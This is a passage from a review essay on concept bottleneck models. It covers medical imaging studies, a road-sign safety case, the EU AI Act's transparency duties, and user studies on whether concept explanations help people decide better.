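Minimal corrections helped both strict bottlenecks, but maximal corrections made every model worse than no correction. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the label predictors had trained on intermediate scores and couldn't handle extreme ones. This is a serious problem in practice because a radiologist who is sure about a margin would naturally enter a value near 1. Training the label predictor on true concept values, as in independent training, might avoid it.

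The side channel was a single unnamed number. Adding it gave the best accuracy before correction, but minimal corrections then had no effect, which suggests that the label predictor relied on this number instead of the concepts. Bunnell and colleagues had expected the network to pick up wider information about the breast, such as its density, which is a strong risk factor for cancer but isn't among the five concepts.

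They also report that all three models outperformed a black-box predictor, which scored 0.850, when a detected lesion had to overlap the true one by at least half to count as a match. When the required overlap was three quarters, the black box scored 0.876 and the three models scored between 0.861 and 0.871. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, which suggests that the bottleneck lowered scores little or not at all on this dataset. All the test images came from the same registry as the training images.

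### Fourteen test datasets, but not a strict bottleneck

Zhong and colleagues tested their system, IBUS, far more widely. They developed it on six datasets with 3,200 patients and tested it on 14 others with 6,741 patients, including consecutive patients from three medical centres. Its area under the curve for distinguishing cancer from benign lesions was 0.824 overall, and it outperformed six other methods on 11 of the 14 datasets.

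However, a radiologist enters the BI-RADS descriptors for IBUS, and the network combines them with features of the image to reach a diagnosis. The diagnosis can depend on parts of the image that no descriptor covers, so the descriptors don't fully explain it. The comparison also favours IBUS, because it receives an expert's reading of each lesion while the rival methods work from images. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the radiologist's skill.

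The descriptors affect IBUS's predictions. Retraining the model without the margin descriptors lowered the area under the curve to 0.781, the largest drop from removing any group of descriptors. For one malignant tumour, removing the word "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.744.

IBUS also predicts a BI-RADS grade, which can be used to check its diagnosis. Zhong and colleagues flagged lesions with a predicted grade of 2 (benign) but a cancer probability above 0.5, and lesions with a predicted grade of 5 (the most suspicious in their data) but a probability below 0.5. After they excluded the flagged cases, no cancers remained in grade 2 and no benign lesions in grade 5. They caution that this doesn't prove the check would reduce errors in a clinic.

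The grades themselves are inaccurate, with the top prediction right for 28.5% of lesions on average across the grades. This rises to 83.4% when any of the top five predictions can count, but random guessing would score 83.3% if those are five different grades out of six. IBUS still seems to have helped its users, as eight radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 0.679 to 0.740 when they used it.

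Some other designs weaken the second step, from concepts to diagnosis, in a different way. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a vision-language model scores the concepts in a skin lesion, and a language model then names the diagnosis from the predicted concepts alone. However, the language model provides no weights from which a dermatologist could calculate each concept's contribution.

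### When the hospital changes

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, asked whether medical concepts protect a model from shortcuts such as recognising the hospital. Their method, KnoBo, works as follows on chest x-rays:

1. Search 5.5 million medical articles for passages about each diagnosis and have GPT-4 turn them into questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Use the new questions for further searches until there are 150 concepts.
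2. Have a language model read the reports from a separate collection of x-rays and judge whether each report implies a concept. Train a small classifier for every concept on these labels.
3. Train a linear label predictor on the concept probabilities, with a penalty for weights that contradict medical knowledge.

For the penalty, a language model is used to label whether each concept should count for the diagnosis (s = 1) or against it (s = −1). The penalty on a weight w is |tanh(w) − s|, where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. If ground-glass opacity should count towards an infection, the penalty is 0.04 for a weight of 2 and 1.96 for a weight of −2.

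Yang and colleagues then created misleading training sets. In one, all the x-rays of one class came from one source and all those of the other class from another. The test images reversed the pairing, so a model that had learned to recognise the source would be wrong almost every time. Other tests did the same with sex, age, race and the patient's position. The table gives average accuracy. Guessing would score 50% in the first two columns for each type of image.

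| Model | X-rays: same pairing | X-rays: reversed | X-rays: ordinary datasets | Skin: same pairing | Skin: reversed | Skin: ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear classifier on a frozen network | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| LaBo (concept model) | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
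| Concept labels, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

(Averaging KnoBo's five separate results for skin images with reversed pairings gives 71.9%, slightly above the figure in the paper's summary.)

KnoBo was much more robust than the black-box network, but only partly because of its bottleneck. LaBo, also a concept bottleneck model, did little better than the linear classifier on x-rays and slightly worse on skin lesions. A network that learned from KnoBo's concept labels but had no bottleneck came within four points of KnoBo on x-rays. Most of KnoBo's robustness on x-rays seems to come from learning medical concepts on separate images without the misleading pairing. The bottleneck made a larger difference on skin lesions, mainly because of one test with two hospitals, in Barcelona and Vienna. KnoBo scored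 77.5% on that test, and the network without a bottleneck scored 27.9%.

KnoBo's robustness came with lower accuracy on ordinary skin datasets, where it scored 6.2 percentage points below the black-box network. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a large collection of skin images with reports, which forced them to use captions written by GPT-4V. Even with its medical knowledge, KnoBo scored below 50% on the x-ray tests for age and position, so it still followed the misleading cue more often than not.

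These tests used existing datasets, rearranged to create an extreme problem. They are good evidence about shortcuts, but they don't replace a trial at a new hospital, where the differences are usually less extreme and unknown in advance.

A change of hospital can also make corrections less useful. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), correcting concepts on medical images from new sources often requires specialist knowledge and doesn't improve performance consistently. To make wrong concepts easier to spot, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tie each concept to the region of the medical image where the model found it. They report performance comparable to standard concept bottleneck models.

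### Eye tumours at one hospital

The strongest evidence that concept models can be accurate comes from a study of a rare disease. For *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected images of 750 patients at Beijing Tongren Hospital. Each patient had one of three types of tumour in the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina. The images came from ultrasound and from two scans that use fluorescent dyes.

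GPT-4 extracted concepts from the medical reports of 97 patients. Two senior ophthalmologists checked the list, removed five concepts and added 12, which left 103. The model then works like a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, with one vector for each concept.

It reached an F1 score of 91.0%, compared with 89.2% for the black-box network. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two are best treated as equal. When Wu and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with CLIP, the score fell to 28.8%, and versions of CLIP adapted to medical images reached only 52.5% and 57.2%. This confirms the worry that CLIP is a poor substitute for expert annotation in medicine because it is weak on specialised images.

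The concepts also appeared to help trainees, whose average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.5%. But the training and test patients came from the same hospital, so the results don't show whether the concept vectors would work at other hospitals.

*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås, 2024) compares two ways to explain the grading of retinal damage from diabetes, concept bottleneck models and a method that uses concept vectors to explain an existing network. In colonoscopy, *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* uses 62 concepts and reports an F1 score of 95.2%, comparable to its black-box baseline.

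### Expensive labels and signs without names

All of these projects needed a source of concept labels. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls the annotation burden of ordinary concept bottleneck models substantial. Zhong and colleagues list the time their radiologists spent on descriptors as a limitation, and plan to use a language model to extract descriptors from written reports.

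Reports are cheaper than new annotations, but they leave things out. A radiologist who doesn't mention a finding may have judged it absent or may not have thought it worth recording. *ConceptM3oE* (2026), a model for tissue samples, ignores a concept during training for any patient whose pathology report doesn't mention it, instead of treating the concept as absent. This avoids the problem Koh and colleagues had with the zeros in their knee annotations.

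Some information in an image has no accepted name. A strict bottleneck leaves it out, while a side channel uses it without identifying it for the doctor. A developer could instead search a trained network for new features and ask specialists to name them. De Santis and colleagues use GPT-4.1 for the naming. However, a medical name can make a shortcut seem clinically meaningful. Stammer and colleagues warn that in any concept bottleneck model, a plausible concept-based explanation may create unwarranted trust, whether or not it is accurate.

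### Medical concepts at several levels

Researchers have tested the hierarchical methods described earlier mainly on birds, scenes and everyday objects. Panousis and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Hill and colleagues report no results on medical images for their hierarchical models, so their findings give little evidence about whether a hierarchy would help a doctor.

Several medical models do use levels, but in other ways. *ConceptM3oE* has two levels of concepts for tissue samples. The first contains five features that pathologists describe in reports, such as the amount of dead tissue, graded from "absent" upwards. The second contains molecular markers measured in laboratory tests. The levels differ in where the evidence comes from. A marker isn't a kind or part of a tissue feature, so the consistency rule doesn't apply.

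*Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2026) comes closer to following that rule. Its model arranges labels in three levels, from nine broad regions of the chest down to 28 findings and diseases. Training penalises contradictions between a label and its parent. The model can also predict several labels at each level, unlike a search restricted to a single path. However, the levels consist of labels, and the design does not make a final diagnosis depend on named concepts.

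The levels in *MVP-CBM* (2025) are layers of the image network. The method measures which layers correspond best to each group of diagnostic concepts. This may help the model detect those concepts, but it doesn't show a clinician how they relate to one another.

Skin lesion classification would be a good task for testing a real concept hierarchy, since "atypical pigment network" belongs under "pigment network". A useful trial would need annotations at both levels from more than one dermatologist, and images from at least two hospitals.

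### A safety argument for road signs

Engineers who build safety-critical systems often have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses a concept bottleneck model in a safety case for a car that recognises road signs. The car should hand control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign, so missing one is dangerous.

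The safety argument is a diagram that breaks a main goal, that the system meets its safety requirements, into smaller goals with evidence for each. One difficulty is the semantic gap, the difference between what engineers intend and what they specify. The requirement "recognise roadwork signs" doesn't define what makes something a roadwork sign, and a black-box network has to learn that from examples.

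The researchers describe the 43 types of sign with 43 concepts, divided into main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. This adds evidence in three places:

- **Requirements.** For an ordinary network, engineers can require a minimum recall and precision for roadwork signs. With concepts, they can also require a minimum recall for "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site symbol" on those signs.
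- **Checks while driving.** Every sign should have exactly one main colour, one shape and at most one border colour. If the predicted concepts break a rule, the system can raise an alarm.
- **Analysis of failures.** The Hamming distance counts how many concepts the model got wrong for an image, so engineers can look at the worst cases first.

In one example, the model failed to detect the yellow colour, white border and square shape of a priority sign and labelled it "no entry". The missing colour and shape broke two rules, so the system could have flagged the mistake.

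The paper's other examples show that these checks catch nonsensical combinations of concepts but miss a plausible description of the wrong sign. Its best concept model missed one roadwork sign, which it labelled "yield" because it didn't detect the construction symbol. The remaining concepts, a white triangle with a red border, break none of the rules. The Hamming distance is 1, the smallest possible error, even though the safety case is meant to prevent exactly this mistake. In another image, the model mistook an ice warning for "keep right" and got seven concepts wrong, but the concepts it predicted were consistent with each other and also passed every rule.

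Costa de Araujo and colleagues also checked whether the labels and concepts agreed on 12,630 test images.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero shows only that the label predictor has learned 43 combinations of binary inputs, one for each type of sign, so it is weaker evidence that the model is coherent than the researchers suggest. The concept labels are also class-level, so, as with the birds, a network could meet the recall requirement for "triangular" by recognising the whole sign. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that correlated concepts make it hard to know whether the model has learned each one. They also accept that the concept predictor is still a black box.

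The concept model provided extra evidence but made almost three times as many errors as an ordinary network of the same design. Over 50 training runs, its accuracy averaged 97.34%, compared with 99.06% for the ordinary network. Its recall for roadwork signs was also about two percentage points lower. Costa de Araujo and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the view, which Rudin shares, that interpretability needn't reduce accuracy. They attribute the lower accuracy partly to hard concepts, which they chose to avoid leakage, and expect further refinement to narrow the gap. A safety case would have to show that the checks prevent more harm than the additional errors cause, which their experiment didn't measure. They also note that road signs are unusually easy to describe, and that concepts for recognising pedestrians would be much harder to define.

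### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which can include software in medical devices. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The Act doesn't require a concept bottleneck or any other particular kind of model. Readable and correctable concepts could help a developer meet these duties, but users could not rely on a list of concepts to interpret the output if it didn't match what the model detects. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028,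 according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, which included medical devices when the Act was adopted.

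## Whether people decide better with concept explanations

To test whether concept explanations help the people who oversee a model, researchers can ask people whether they like the explanations, as Xie and colleagues did with their two-level model. They can also test whether people can predict the model's output, measure how much people trust the model, or compare the decisions people make with and without explanations.

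Even if people like concept explanations, can use them to predict what the model will say and trust the model more because of them, they won't necessarily make better decisions. For example, a doctor who trusts the model more because it lists its concepts might accept a wrong diagnosis that she would have rejected on her own.

To measure whether concept explanations improve decisions, a study also needs a group that sees only the model's label. Someone who is right 70% of the time can reach 80% by copying a model that is right 80% of the time, without reading any concepts. The radiologists in Zhong and colleagues' study had higher sensitivity when they used IBUS, but comparing their results with and without it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model's answer.

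### Ten emails or ten sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues included such a group in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They recruited native English speakers from the UK online and analysed the answers of 705 people. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model classified eight of the ten correctly.

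Participants got one of four levels of support: no help, the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could switch on and off to recalculate the label. The sparrow concepts were visible features such as "striped chest". The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were more subjective. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the values for the sparrows and 74% for the emails.

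The table shows how often participants were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The approximate values are calculated from the rounded figures beside them and could be off by four or five points.)

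For the emails, people did significantly better with each of the three kinds of support than with no help (p = .043 for the label, p < .001 for fixed concepts and p = .002 for editable ones). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the support had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when it is below .05. The three kinds of support didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no sign that adding concepts to the label helped overall.

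For the sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the unaided group (p = .016 and p = .005), but the label-only group did not (p = .512). But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group (p = 1 for fixed concepts and p = .637 for editable ones), so the gap between 79% and 83% could easily be chance.

### When the model was wrong

An explanation is most useful when it helps people notice a wrong answer. On the sparrows that the model misclassified, all three supported groups did worse than people working alone, although none of these differences was significant. The wrong label seems to have misled people even when they were shown the concepts.

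The results were more encouraging for emails, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = .047). Editable concepts had no significant advantage, which is odd if seeing the concepts is what helped. Each participant saw only two wrong answers, drawn from six emails or four photographs, so a few unusual items could have strongly affected the results.

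### The third who never edited a concept

In the groups that could edit concepts, 31 of the 87 people who judged emails and 30 of the 86 who judged sparrows never changed one. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = .049). Before this exclusion, concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the label alone.

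The exclusion could produce such a gap even if editing were useless. Suppose a third of the people in every group are careless and score 75%, and the rest score 84%. Every group then averages 81%. If the careless people are the ones who never edit, dropping them from one group raises its average to 84% and leaves the others at 81%.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't improve accuracy comparably on the emails. Their own estimates weaken this argument. The exclusion raised the editable group's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), relative to unaided participants, by about 36% for the sparrows and 24% for the emails. Participants were no more accurate on the emails where they edited a concept than on the others (82% against 83%),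 so the 24% increase probably reflects the kind of person who edits.

Comparisons within the sparrow group provide better evidence. Participants were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others (p < .001), and the difference persisted among people who edited at least once. The analysis accounted for differences between participants and between photographs, so motivation alone probably doesn't explain the result. But participants chose when to edit, and may have done so when the features were clearest. Requiring a random half of the participants to check every concept would be a cleaner test.

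Bogani and colleagues attribute the gain from 83% to 86% mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors. After the exclusion, accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the sparrows the model misclassified and from 89% to 91% on the others. However, the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the rise on misclassified sparrows adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to overall accuracy, while the rise on the others adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The people who edited were significantly more accurate than the label-only group only when the model was right (91% against 85%, p = .031). Editing may have helped them accept the model's correct predictions more than it helped them reject the wrong ones.

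### Which concepts people changed

Participants made an average of 6.9 concept changes over ten emails and 9.6 over ten sparrows. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones on the emails, and 33% and 5% on the sparrows. They could evidently tell many errors from correct values, but they left most errors in place.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to identify and users are willing to edit them. It is hard to tell which of these conditions matters, because the study used only two tasks and they differed in several ways at once. The tasks also differed in how much correcting the concepts could improve accuracy. For the sparrows, replacing the model's predicted concept values with the annotated ones raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. For the test emails, it raised accuracy only from 92.3% to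 about 93%, so even perfect editing would have done little for the email model on average.

Two of the sparrow concepts were named after features they weren't trained on. The researchers trained one on the annotation "brown crown" and the other on the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, then renamed them "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow" to make them easier to interpret. A participant who saw no crest and switched off "crested head" was therefore changing the score for a brown crown.

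### A small fall in trust

Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three supported groups in either task. After the researchers excluded people who never edited, one of the eight trust ratings differed. Those who edited agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice (on a seven-point scale, medians of 3.5 against 4 for the emails, and 4 against 5 for the sparrows).

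People who check concepts see more of the model's mistakes, so a small fall in the rating would make sense, but this comparison has the same self-selection problem. The lower rating was also no more accurate, because the model did do better than novices. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% or 73% for unaided participants.

Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows, people with fixed concepts tended to follow the model's correct labels less often as the number of wrong concepts increased. People who could edit the concepts showed no such decline. The two trends differed significantly (p = .042), though neither was significant by itself.

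The study excluded 38% of the people recruited for the sparrow task because they failed attention checks or switched away from the study. Most of those who failed the checks were in the unaided group, so the people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, and the study may therefore understate the benefit of support. A larger limitation for medicine is that the participants were laypeople choosing between two classes, using photographs chosen to show every concept.

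### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They all saw the model's label and its scores for 22 SkinCon concepts, and they could change the scores with sliders. One of the two groups also saw saliency maps. The model classified 70% of these images correctly.

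The participants were right 78.3% of the time. The seven who edited concepts averaged 78.6% and the five who didn't averaged 78.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful among twelve people. No one worked without the model or saw only its label, so the study can't show whether the model helped. The participants had no patient histories and only one image of each case.

The specialists' edits generally moved the concept values closer to the annotations, but mostly didn't make the model's diagnosis more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. This is a reason not to rely on simulated interventions. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the specialists rely on different concepts.

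Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often participants agreed with the model. Participants agreed with its initial label 82% of the time when they edited nothing and 66% of the time when they edited something. The paper interprets the second figure as well-calibrated trust because it is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But a participant who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to edit, so disagreement may have caused the editing. Matching percentages also don't show that people trusted the right answers. For example, if a model labels seven of ten images correctly, a doctor who accepts four of the correct labels and all three wrong ones agrees with it 70% of the time but is right only 40% of the time.

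In their second experiment, Furby and colleagues had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with suggestions from a model that read the cards. The players were divided into eight groups of 13. The model's concepts were facts such as the total of the player's hand. In tests, one model chose the best move 98.9% of the time and a deliberately weakened one did so 81.3% of the time.

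Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the suggestion (91.0% against 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% against 78.1% with the weaker one). The combined difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = .042), which looks for an effect in one direction only, but a two-tailed test would give about .08. Editing brought no significant gain. With the weaker model and no saliency maps, players who edited were right 84.3% of the time, against 75.7% for those who had the sliders but didn't use them, though again the players chose whether to edit.

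Players who edited the concepts agreed with the model more often but weren't significantly more accurate, and Furby and colleagues warn of over-trust. For the accurate model, too little trust seems the bigger problem, since players would probably have done better by copying every suggestion. Bogani and colleagues, who used simple switches in their own study, say sliders are confusing for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

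### Eight concepts or thirty-two

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts because of an earlier experiment in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The experiment tested how well people can predict a model's output, not how well they make decisions. The 125 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of scenes, marked which listed concepts were present, and guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. The interface added up each class's score from the concepts they marked. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

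| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took more time and missed more concepts when the lists were longer. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept on the list of eight and 1.4 seconds per concept on the list of 32. Even at 1.4 seconds each, checking the 112 bird concepts would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. The concepts gave little advantage over example images, and the results varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points for the predictions.

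Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32 concepts, but their evidence for that limit is participants' stated preferences. When participants were offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The researchers didn't test more than 32 concepts on the recognition task, and participants' ability to predict the model's output didn't fall as the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also point out that a developer debugging a model might accept a longer list than these participants did.

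### What levels would do to the user's load

A hierarchy could shorten the list of concepts a user has to check. Eight parent concepts with eight sub-concepts each make 72 concepts in all. If two parents are present and the user opens only those, she checks 8 + 16 = 24 concepts. At the speeds Ramaswamy and colleagues measured, checking three lists of eight would take about 52 seconds, and checking a flat list of 72 would take about 104.

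But if she overlooks a parent, she also misses all its sub-concepts. If she recognises 72% of the parents that are present, and then 72% of the sub-concepts under each parent she opens, she finds 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% of the sub-concepts. People found 57% with a flat list of 32, so the hierarchy would save time without helping her notice more. These figures come from people searching photographs of scenes, and checking scores that a model has already filled in may be easier.

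Some hierarchical models don't shorten the list at all. The coarse-to-fine model, for example, has about 104 active species names per bird. Users also have to keep track of what each edit does, and few would expect that confirming "onions" can switch off "carrots".

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* leaves the effect of finer interventions on users' cognitive load to future work, since its user study asked only about the names and image labels of sub-concepts. Hill and colleagues have since added a third level, which gives users more values to check. Researchers could measure the load by giving people the same concepts as a flat or nested list, then comparing how long they take and how many of the model's wrong labels they catch.
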